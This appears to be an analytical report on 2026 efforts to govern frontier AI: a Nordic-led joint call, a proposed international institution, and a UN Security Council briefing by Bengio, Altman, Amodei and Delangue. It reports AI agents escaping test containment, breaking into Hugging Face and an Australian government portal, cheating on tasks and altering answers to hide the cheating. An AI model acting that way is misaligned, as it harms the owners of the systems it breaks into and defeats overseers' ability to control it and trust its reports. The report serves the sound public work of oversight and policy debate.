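The first demand is for "transparent safety protocols" that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.

A company's promise to test its models makes testing mandatory only if someone can enforce it. The signatories addressed their demand for mandatory testing to the companies and did not call for legislation, so it is unclear whether they wanted laws or a commitment among the companies. The difference would matter most when a model did badly on a test, because a law could also ban the model's release, whereas a company bound only by its own protocol could change it.

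"Sufficient access" is equally open to interpretation. An evaluator who can only query the finished product will learn how it behaves with its safeguards on. The evaluator needs a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do without them, and may also need the model's internal workings and training records to learn why it behaves as it does. Developers have commercial reasons to refuse this last kind of access. They also have security reasons, because they would have to protect every copy held outside the company. The signatories did not say who would settle disputes about access or decide whether an evaluator is qualified.

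The word "pre-deployment" creates a more serious gap. The signatories justified their call partly by citing incidents in which AI systems escaped tests and entered real systems. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a rule about testing before release might never have applied to it. The break-in happened during a test, and more testing under the same conditions would have created more chances for a break-in. A requirement aimed at those events would have to set conditions for the tests themselves and cover models from the time developers first run them as agents.

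*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026), a paper on who inside and outside an AI company can halt a decision, offers one definition of control by which to judge the demand. For McKee, control depends on a person who can notice that something has gone badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo its effects, and who would face consequences for failing to act. Testing helps with detection, and an independent evaluator can challenge a company's judgement. But the joint call, which has "control" in its title, gives nobody the authority to stop or reverse anything.

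### What they want from governments

The second demand is that governments and regional organisations such as the EU coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust.

Australia's experience shows that the word "serious" can be read in different ways. When the call appeared with Albanese's name on it, his government had received OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal eleven days earlier and had not yet told the public. Little of value was taken, so Australia might not have had to report the break-in to anyone under a rule based on harm. It would have been an important report under a rule based on the system's behaviour, because the agent had bypassed a government's protections without being asked to.

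A working arrangement would also need a deadline for reports and a designated recipient. Governments can share only what companies have told them or what they have discovered themselves, so this demand depends on a duty for companies to disclose, which the first demand does not include. If only governments had been required to report, Norway and Canada could not have received a report of the Medicare break-in until OpenAI finally told the Australian government.

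The clause on access for all regions addresses some concerns developing countries raised in the general debate, and it may have made the call easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign. The signatories also wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Rich countries also had reason to worry about access, because in June the US government barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company had to suspend both models for every customer. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told Chan that such cut-offs could leave Europe and Canada "in an extremely vulnerable position". Carney concluded that Canada needed to "build out and diversify".

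A similar order would also make independent evaluation abroad impossible. Even an institute with excellent staff in Singapore or Nairobi could be unable to examine an American model. Access to "trusted evaluation" could therefore mean either that each region tests the models itself or that it sees, and has grounds to believe, the results of someone else's tests. Results are easier to share across borders than models, and an American developer would probably agree to share results first.

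### The proposed international institution

The most ambitious idea, which takes up a single sentence, is that UN member states should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers an agreed response when a model reaches it.

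Paraphrases of this sentence vary in strength. Stanciuc wrote that UN members should "consider" a new body, which is a fair paraphrase. Stubb went further in the Finnish press release, encouraging them to act so that such bodies would exist. In the fact box with the Norwegian broadcaster NRK's launch report, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026), the institution summons states that cross the agreed limits, which would make it something like a court. Under the official wording, a crossed threshold leads to a meeting, and no state is accused of anything.

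**Setting standards.** A standard might specify which tests a developer must run, or how securely it must isolate an agent during testing. To write one, the institution would need to know what current models can do and which tests reveal it, and the companies hold most of that knowledge. The signatories did not say whether states or technical experts would adopt the standards, by what majority, or whether they would be binding. In their second demand, they also asked governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards, but did not explain how the two sets would fit together.

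The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, shows how such a system can work. Its council of member states adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A country that does not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and other countries may refuse to recognise aircraft certificates and pilot licences that fall below the minimum. The risk of refusal pushes countries to meet the standards because their airlines want to land abroad.

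A frontier model does not have to land in other countries, the way an aircraft on an international route does. Its developer can run it at home and serve foreign customers over the internet, or use it only for research, so other countries have no certificate to refuse. They could block the service, as the EU can under its own law, but they would lose its benefits. A new ICAO standard also usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption, and a rule for frontier AI written that slowly would describe models that developers had already replaced.

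**Enabling verification.** Verifying a rule means comparing what a company or country does with what it has promised. The institution might need to know where the large data centres are, what their owners are training in them, and what the tests of each model found. The verb "enable" leaves open whether the institution would send its own inspectors or only approve methods for others to use. The signatories also did not specify who would judge a suspected breach or what the penalty would be.

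The obvious comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under its safeguards agreements, states declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations by measuring stocks, taking samples and watching storage sites. If the inspectors' findings do not match a state's declaration and the state cannot explain the difference, the agency's 35-country board can find it in breach and refer the case to the Security Council.

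Nuclear material suits this method because it is physical and scarce. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that a company can copy in minutes and an intruder can steal without removing the original. Inspectors could count a data centre's chips and measure its power use, but they could not determine from either what a model can do.

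Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic. They argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This shifts the focus from the finished file to the process that produces it, which gives them more to inspect, such as training runs, test records and release decisions.

Even if they are right about the technique, the politics differ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's inspections, while its five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily and only at sites they choose. Copying that bargain for AI would mean inspecting countries such as Finland and Kenya while leaving the United States and China largely exempt. Useful verification would have to begin with the leading countries, because they have the most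 to hide from each other. The IAEA also had a superpower's support from the start. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly in December 1953, and it was founded in 1957.

**Convening states** is the most original of the three functions and perhaps the easiest to start. Governments would meet to discuss a model once it reached a certain level of ability, but the signatories named no threshold. Plausible candidates are the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, to guide a beginner in making a biological weapon, or to carry out AI research alone. Developers already use such thresholds in their safety policies, and each company sets and interprets its own. The EU's AI Act relies partly on the amount of computing used in training, which is simpler to measure but only loosely related to what the model can do.

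Somebody would then have to report that a model had crossed the line. For a comparable problem, the World Health Organization (WHO) requires countries to notify it of a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing the event. The director-general consults a committee of experts before deciding whether to declare an emergency, and can declare one even if the affected country objects. The declaration comes with nonbinding recommendations on matters such as travel and vaccination.

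That system is workable because of two features of epidemics that AI lacks. A disease spreads to hospitals in other countries, so a government can rarely conceal it for long. A new ability in an AI model may be known only to the developer that measured it, and the developer may misread its own evidence, as OpenAI did with its agents' message board. Nobody owns an epidemic or profits from its growth, but a company whose model crosses a threshold gains something valuable, and so does its government. Large states can also leave such a system, as the United States did when it completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026.

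The sentence does not cover what happens after the meeting. Governments meeting about a dangerous model would need to have agreed beforehand on what they could ask for, such as a delay in release or a joint evaluation. Otherwise they would start negotiating just when the developer and its host country had the strongest reasons to proceed.

### The criticism and the sponsors' answers

Two Norwegian professors gave the bluntest assessments in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), which NRK published on 28 September. Morten Goodwin, who teaches AI at the University of Agder, said the call had no real power because Støre's signature does not determine what an American company develops. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, confirmed that it was not legally binding, with no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions, and described it as a promise to want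 to make rules. He thought the politicians needed to show that they were dealing with the problem but knew they had no power over the companies.

Langford is right about the law, and the sponsors have not claimed otherwise. When NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he partly conceded the point. But he said governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means they had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research, with global consequences. That is a reason to try diplomacy, but it does not show that this text will achieve anything. The best evidence of that would be action by the signatories, who could start sharing incident reports with each other without permission from Washington or Beijing.

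The absence of the United States and China is harder to answer. Eriksen reported that Støre himself accepts that international control cannot succeed without them. Speaking to the Wall Street Journal from Ottawa, Støre presented the call as some leaders taking responsibility while the American president cared only about beating China. But the two countries may not be equally opposed. Trump rejected international control outright in his speech to the Assembly, whereas China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China could still endorse the call later, though a body that included China but not the United States might be even less acceptable to Washington.

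McKee examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost every one began as a single rule at a single point, introduced by one party that did not wait for the others. This gives the sponsors only limited support for starting while a superpower is missing, because McKee proposes that one AI laboratory could take the first step alone, by publishing who in the company can say no. Unlike a laboratory, which controls its own models, Finland and Norway would be setting rules for models that other people control. The founding of the IAEA also suggests that an institution with inspectors needs at least one of the leading powers early on. McKee's pattern fits national or EU law better.

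Goodwin also complained that Europe was again taking the initiative to regulate when it should innovate. He supports regulating large technology companies and did not dismiss the long-term value of such appeals, but he said the race was happening now. In his press statement, Støre partly anticipated this criticism by listing economic growth, scientific breakthroughs and better public services among the benefits of AI and limiting his concern to the most advanced models. Several signatories were also trying to both regulate and innovate. In June, the European Commission had presented plans to strengthen European AI, and Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop alternatives. It is uncertain whether they can catch up with American companies, but testing requirements for the most capable models would fall mainly on those companies.

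In *Statement*, a response from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls at the UN for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but wanted practical solutions because the situation was so urgent. His complaint is close to the opposite of Goodwin's, because he wants governments to go further and faster in controlling AI. By that measure, the weakest part of the joint call is its third demand, which goes no further than "explore" and sets no deadline.

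A new institution would also join several existing bodies. The UN already has the Scientific Panel to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue to bring governments together. A network of government testing institutes was founded in 2024 with members including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the EU. It could do much of the work on common tests, and it had the advantage of including countries that did not sign the call. The sponsors addressed this overlap by putting the instruction to build on existing mechanisms ahead of the new institution in their text. They did not say which mechanisms they meant or what those mechanisms could not do.

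Some of the competing proposals came from the sponsors' allies. Carney had proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff and colleagues. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates financial rules among the large economies without a treaty or enforcement powers. Britain's Andy Burnham wanted to broker a global AI agreement while his country chairs the G20. A G20 agreement would involve the United States and China, but of the 20 countries that signed the joint call, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye are G20 members.

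### After the launch

The sponsors left the statement open for other leaders to endorse. A week later, Eriksen still counted 22 signatories in his article, though its summary refers to Støre and 22 others, which implies 23. By early December 2026, apparently no draft of the institution's mandate had been published and no date had been set for negotiating one.

The clearest progress on the first two demands came through a separate French initiative. On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies backed the Paris Call, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), Finland joined and Stubb took part by video.

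OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. On shutdown, the Paris Call went further than the joint call, which had asked companies for tests and evaluations but not for a way to stop a system. It also had the support of companies that build the models and of France, which had stayed out of the Nordic initiative. Yet the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth, much as the Norwegian professors had said of the earlier text. A company that promises a shutdown mechanism still decides when to use it, unless a government or an independent supervisor can order it to.

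On 13 November, the Norwegian government appointed an expert group to quickly assess what AI means for the country's fundamental security interests, according to *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026), a press release from Micaelsen's ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet.

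## The Security Council briefing on frontier AI: France's case and the four briefers

France had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, but it held the presidency of the Security Council in September and used it to put frontier AI before the UN's most powerful body. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and that member proposes the programme of meetings, usually including one prominent event on a subject it chooses. Decisions to hold a meeting or invite speakers are procedural, so they need nine votes and no permanent member can veto them. The timing also helped France, because many foreign ministers are already in New York in late September.

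Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, chaired the ministerial briefing on 23 September. Its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A French official had given the order of speakers the day before, according to The Brussels Times's *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, would speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face would then speak, both by video link.

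Barrot explained his decision a month later in a first-person article for the French journal Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused serious accidents over the summer even though both companies had promised to secure them better. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. For that reason he had decided to summon the companies' heads.

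The Security Council's rules of procedure let it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, but they don't oblige a private person to attend or answer questions. France therefore could not summon Altman and Amodei. Both attended by choice, and each decided what to tell the Council about his own company.

### Why France thought AI belonged in the Council

France told the Council that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain. That is how New York University's Center on International Cooperation summarised the case in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

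1. AI gives more people access to expertise that they could use to cause harm in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.
2. The spread of such expertise can threaten international peace and security.
3. The Security Council is responsible for dealing with threats to international peace and security.
4. Therefore the spread of such expertise through AI is a matter for the Council.

The third premise comes from the UN Charter and is hard to dispute. The second has a good precedent for biological and chemical weapons, because in 2004 the Council declared in resolution 1540 that their proliferation threatens international peace. The Council has made no comparable general finding about hacking skills, which are already widespread and which governments use against each other.

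The evidence for the first premise differs between the three fields. The summer's break-ins showed that AI agents can carry out a long intrusion on their own. But those agents were running inside the companies, often with their usual safeguards off, so the break-ins do not establish how much help an ordinary customer could get. In biology and chemistry, an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which a model can explain but not supply.

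Even if all the premises are true, the argument proves little about what the Council should do. Chemistry courses and the internet also spread dual-use knowledge, and nobody proposes that the Council oversee them. France would need to show that AI increases the danger enough to justify international action, but the argument includes no estimate of the increase.

Barrot makes a different argument in his article, one that doesn't depend on anyone wanting to do harm. He wrote that the incidents showed that models can act outside the limits their designers intended, and this makes the models themselves a threat. This argument fits the summer's events much better than the dual-use argument does, since no terrorist or hostile government directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The threat is also international, since agents built in California entered a company that Barrot described as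 Franco-American, and another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. The argument's weakness is that it relies on a forecast that more capable models will do worse, because the damage so far has been far smaller than what the Council normally deals with.

The two arguments also lead to different remedies. If the danger is that people misuse AI, governments can restrict who gets access to the most dangerous abilities, but that does nothing about a model that escapes from its developer's own test. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, spoke mainly about the second danger. He told the Council that AI's abilities must grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global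 mechanism for governing AI. France was asking for restraint while pursuing frontier models of its own, as Macron had told the General Assembly the day before.

### Was it the first meeting of its kind?

Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, called this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc noted. The Center on International Cooperation made the same claim and included possible loss of human control among those risks. But the Council had already held three formal meetings on AI, and speakers had raised these risks at two of them.

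Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on the risks of AI in July 2023 (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). China told the meeting that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the few large companies leading the AI race could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of systems that people do not yet understand and that are prone to "chaotic or unpredictable behavior" (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). He wanted governments to work on ways to test these systems for their abilities, possible misuses and safety flaws.

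The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). Guterres focused on war, describing recent conflicts as testing grounds for military AI and expressing particular alarm about the possibility of combining AI with nuclear weapons (UN Geneva, 2024). This is also a question of human control, but over the decision to use force. A nuclear command system could be dangerous even if its AI did exactly what its designers wanted.

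In September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate, in which countries outside the Council can also speak. The speakers included Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University. Guterres listed four priorities: human control over the use of force, consistent regulation, reliable information during conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. Choi argued for smaller models that more countries could afford to build, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

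Bengio's speech that day is the main evidence against the claim of a first. He told the Council that scientists did not know how to design AI that reliably follows instructions. If models became more capable than people without any guarantee of safety, he said, people could permanently lose control of them, putting humanity at risk. He also called for international red lines and for technology to verify that countries keep their agreements.

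The Council had heard the warning about loss of control before 2026, but as one subject among several, so the claim is right only with the word "specifically". Members had also held an informal dialogue on AI as recently as 2 September, according to *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation's study of the Council's record on the subject.

France's meeting differed more clearly from the three earlier ones in its speakers. Guterres had briefed the Council at all three, but he was not among the four briefers this time. Three of the four ran AI companies. Anthropic had sent a co-founder in 2023, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had spoken in 2024, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had never addressed the Council before.

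### Bengio on the agents and the race

In 2025, Bengio asked the Council to prepare for possibilities "even if their probability is small". As examples of harm already under way, he cited fake images and chatbots that endangered people in mental health crises. A year later, he told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". He named the same three threats (catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control), but could now cite recorded cases.

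Yoshua Bengio said in the published text of his speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that AI agents from leading companies had acted against instructions. He said they had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said.

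This fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. It describes the industry as a whole less accurately, since Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its four cases and had told its models to attack a fictional target.

Bengio then said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution and use the race as an excuse. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, and attributed it to the companies' own choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," Stanciuc quoted him as saying.

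OpenAI's conduct partly supports Bengio. It paused some of its training after the July break-in without waiting for Anthropic or Google, so a company can slow down alone, at least for some weeks. But the companies' argument is about slowing down for longer, while rivals catch up. Even if every company is choosing to race, each may find it hard to stop alone. Bengio is right that this does not relieve them of responsibility, but appealing to their conscience may not be enough to end the race.

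A law that applied to every competitor would reduce the problem, and Bengio asked for one. According to *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license nuclear power. The operator of a nuclear plant normally has to convince a national regulator that the plant is safe before building it and again before running it. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, whereas a frontier developer in a country without such a law can proceed until somebody shows that its model is dangerous.

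Much would depend on when a developer needs the licence. A licence for release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, which is also a gap in the joint call's demand for testing before deployment. A licence for training would cover them, but regulators would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. The Council could not issue the licences itself. National regulators do that even for nuclear power, so Bengio's proposal depends on the United States and China passing their own laws.

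He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report them, Xinhua reported. The summer's events show the need for a definition, since Barrot calls them accidents, Bengio called them cyberattacks, and OpenAI had described its agents' tasks at RubyGems as benign. Until governments agree on what counts as an incident, they cannot tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent or companies are only reporting more of them.

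Bengio's last request was for international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design. The idea may be sound, but he has an interest in it because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build such systems. Governments that followed his advice would probably fund work like his.

### Altman and Amodei on common standards

Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that people can align it (make it pursue what they intend), monitor it and keep it safe. A licensing authority would impose a similar condition. But in Xinhua's account, Altman did not ask, as Bengio did, for a regulator to judge that evidence and have the power to refuse.

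He did say that governments should have a larger part in the decisions. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic processes must shape them. He also reminded the Council that competing countries had come together before when they faced a powerful new technology. His three principles were more general: people should remain at the centre of decisions about AI, they should receive the benefits of scientific progress and growth, and AI should help individuals realise their potential.

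His practical requests were for three things:

- **Common standards for measuring abilities and risks.** Two developers can now test the same skill with different tasks, tools and numbers of attempts, and get results that nobody can compare. A shared method would let a government see which model is more dangerous.
- **Fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents.** Classification would let officials separate a minor fault from an emergency.
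- **Secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities and threats.** These would connect governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, so publishing it before anyone has repaired it would help the attacker.

The second request invited comparison with OpenAI's own record. According to a later version of the Reuters report, Albanese told reporters elsewhere in New York about the break-in at the Medicare portal while the Council was meeting. Altman was right that the world lacked a fast reporting system, but OpenAI could have emailed the Australian government sooner without one.

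Altman had proposed a more definite arrangement in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted such a forum to set standards and give impartial analysis of abilities and risks. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. The forum could therefore deny access to those who broke the rules, while the institution in the Finnish and Norwegian call has nothing to withhold. But everyone else's access would depend on the United States, and many governments would hesitate to accept that after Washington cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June.

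Amodei opened with the benefits of AI and mentioned a molecular mechanism that Anthropic had just announced, which he said could become a new tool for gene editing. But he warned that, if managed badly, "AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He was most concerned that people might misuse AI, especially to make biological weapons, and that its abilities might grow faster than developers' capacity to control them.

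He proposed cooperation in three areas. The easiest would be narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Agreement is likely because no government would openly defend doing that, but for the same reason the ban would have limited value. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons, with or without AI. A new agreement would add to it only by creating new duties, such as requiring governments to make AI companies block dangerous requests. Even without them, it could be useful practice for governments that have never agreed on an AI rule together.

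Amodei next proposed systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and verify that others are keeping their commitments. This would be much harder, because AI models are more difficult to inspect than plutonium. Anthropic's preferred policy also depends on it, since the company supports slowing down only if the slowdown is coordinated and verifiable.

His third proposal combined common global tests for misuse and loss of control with a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents "significant to global security". A test for misuse measures how much a model can help someone do harm, while a test for loss of control examines what the model does when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it respects a boundary when crossing it would earn a high score.

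Xinhua's account includes no request from either man for slower development, although both had recently called for it. Amodei had gone further in the US in June, arguing that outside experts should have to test new models and that the government should have the power to block those with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. This power is close to Bengio's licence, except that a model could go on sale without an official's approval if none objected in time.

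### Delangue on secrecy and unequal power

Delangue, the only briefer who represented a victim, told the Council that the attack by AI agents on his company, Hugging Face, mattered less than its use of AI to fight them off. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers can also stop it from helping victims examine the hackers' code. The American restrictions therefore hindered Hugging Face's defense against American agents that were running in a test of hacking ability.

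Delangue concluded from this that the greatest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", by which he meant that attackers may have more of it than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries have far more than all the others. His diagnosis differed from those of the other three briefers, though Bengio had also listed the concentration of power as a threat without putting it first.

He wanted companies to be less secretive about their increasingly capable systems. His most specific suggestion was to make them share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did during a task. Outside researchers had to work out who was behind the RubyGems packages from circumstantial evidence, and such records could have settled the question at once. But a full trace of a successful break-in may contain stolen passwords, private data and instructions for repeating the attack. A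 workable rule would have to let companies remove some material or delay publication, and someone outside the company would need to check what had been removed.

Delangue's other remedy was wider use of open-source AI, which people can download, run and change. This put him at odds with the argument made by France, which had invited him. Publishing powerful models can spread harmful expertise, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. It can also reduce inequalities in power by letting a hospital or a small country defend itself without a foreign company's permission. Which effect is larger probably varies by field. Defenders can use AI to find and repair weak software within hours, but downloading a model cannot protect a population from a new virus that quickly. Delangue also has a commercial interest in openness, because his company's main business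 is hosting models that others publish.

He also warned the Council against stories based on fear. He argued that describing AI as if it were human, or with images from science fiction, could frighten the public and should not drive decisions. Bengio had just compared the agents to human criminals. The comparison conveys how serious the actions were, but it also suggests guilt and intention, and a government can require a better-sealed test without settling whether an agent has either.

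### Where the four agreed

| | Bengio | Altman | Amodei | Delangue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Misuse, concentrated power, loss of control | Systems that escape meaningful human control | Misuse, especially biological weapons; loss of control | Unequal access to powerful AI |
| Incidents | Common definition and shared reporting | Fast reporting and classification | Notice of incidents significant to global security | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces |
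| Standards | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Common measures of abilities and risks | Common tests, with verification between states | Standards for monitoring and disclosure |
| Limits on developers | Government licences | Strong evidence of safety before building | A ban on AI-made biological weapons | Less secrecy |

All four briefers wanted better incident reporting, and their agreement carries some weight because they included two companies whose models had broken into other people's systems and one company that had suffered a break-in. But their proposals would cover different incidents. Under Amodei's wording, a company might not have to report the intrusion into the Medicare portal, which hardly affected global security. Delangue's rule would probably cover it. Whether Altman's system would cover it depends on categories that nobody has written yet. Minor incidents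 are useful as warnings. OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems two months before they broke into Hugging Face, and a rule that covered only major incidents would have missed the RubyGems flood.

### Companies as advisers on their own regulation

Three of the four briefers ran AI companies, and the conduct of two of those companies had prompted the meeting. None of the briefers was a Chinese developer or came from a poorer country. One objection is that executives will recommend rules their own firms can easily meet. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ large testing teams, so common tests would cost them less than they would cost a small rival. The two companies would also have great influence over the design of the tests, because they know the models best. An Anthropic co-founder had told the Council in 2023 that companies like his could not be trusted to guarantee safety.

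The speeches partly support the objection. Only Bengio, who sells no AI, asked for licences. Altman's and Amodei's requests to the Council would mostly produce standards, tests and reports, and would not change who decides whether to build a model. But Amodei had already asked for a government power to block his own products, which is hard to explain as self-interest alone. The Council also needed to hear from the companies, since they hold most of the evidence about what their models did. The problem is that it heard this evidence mainly from them, and in one set of prepared speeches, whereas a national parliament could call an executive back and demand documents.

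Bengio addressed a related suspicion, that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. A product that might endanger humanity sounds powerful, and investors may pay more for it. He answered that the agents' behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have validated it. This is convincing for the incidents themselves. Hugging Face published its account before it knew whose agents had attacked it, outside researchers uncovered the RubyGems case, and a British government institute reported another. OpenAI also kept several incidents quiet for weeks or months, which would make no sense if they were meant as advertising.

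The answer is weaker for the larger warnings. Records of a break-in can prove that agents broke in, but not that later models will threaten humanity. Altman and Amodei have expertise on that question, but also a financial stake in it. Their motives don't show whether the warnings are true, because a true warning can also be good for business. Governments would need their own evidence, from tests that the companies neither design nor run.

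## How Council members answered, and what the Council can do about AI

In their replies to the briefers, the five permanent members focused mainly on who should make rules for frontier AI. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, took opposite sides.

### The United States and China

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States. He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or constrain it with new global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted allies and partners to share in AI's benefits. He said dialogue could continue, but it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation quoted him.

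Kratsios had told the Council much the same in September 2025. He said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, and that he preferred national sovereignty to "bureaucratic management" (Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* interpreted that speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy. The US view of the UN's role therefore changed little after the summer's break-ins. The rejection of a pause, however, was a reply to recent calls for slower development from the heads of two leading American companies.

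Kratsios's wording changed slightly. In 2025 he objected to bodies that impose rules, but the "drift" he now objects to can begin with something voluntary. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would not oblige anyone to act. An American diplomat could still reject it as the first step towards governance, or accept it as technical cooperation.

Biological weapons are probably the subject on which the United States is most open to agreement. According to Digital Watch, Trump announced in his 2025 speech to the General Assembly an American project to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. He said the UN could play a "constructive" role. Amodei's narrowest proposal to the Council would ban the use of AI to develop these weapons.

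Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology. He warned against countries forming cliques and against unnamed major powers that seek "digital hegemony". He described AI as "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also asked countries to promote open-source models.

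Those last two requests are hard to combine, because a regulator cannot make a company withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Open release also suits Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models. The warning about cliques fits China's complaints about American limits on chip exports. China's support for governance through the UN is therefore weak evidence that it would let outsiders inspect its laboratories.

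### Britain, France and Russia

British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband agreed with the companies' warnings. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. He told the Council that governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and that people will get the full benefits only once regulation is in place, Shang and Tan reported. A year earlier David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, had told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Britain was now asking for more, because regulation is meant to prevent accidents rather than help a country withstand them. But it planned to pursue common standards through the G20, where the Council has no role.

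France's tone had changed too. In 2025 its delegate praised AI as "the major technological revolution of our century". This time Jean-Noël Barrot compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Delangue had asked the Council to avoid this kind of image. Barrot also compared the state of AI to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom.

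The early history of nuclear control is less encouraging than Barrot implied. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused, and the Security Council never adopted the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency began 11 years later, with narrower powers. By then, three countries had tested nuclear weapons.

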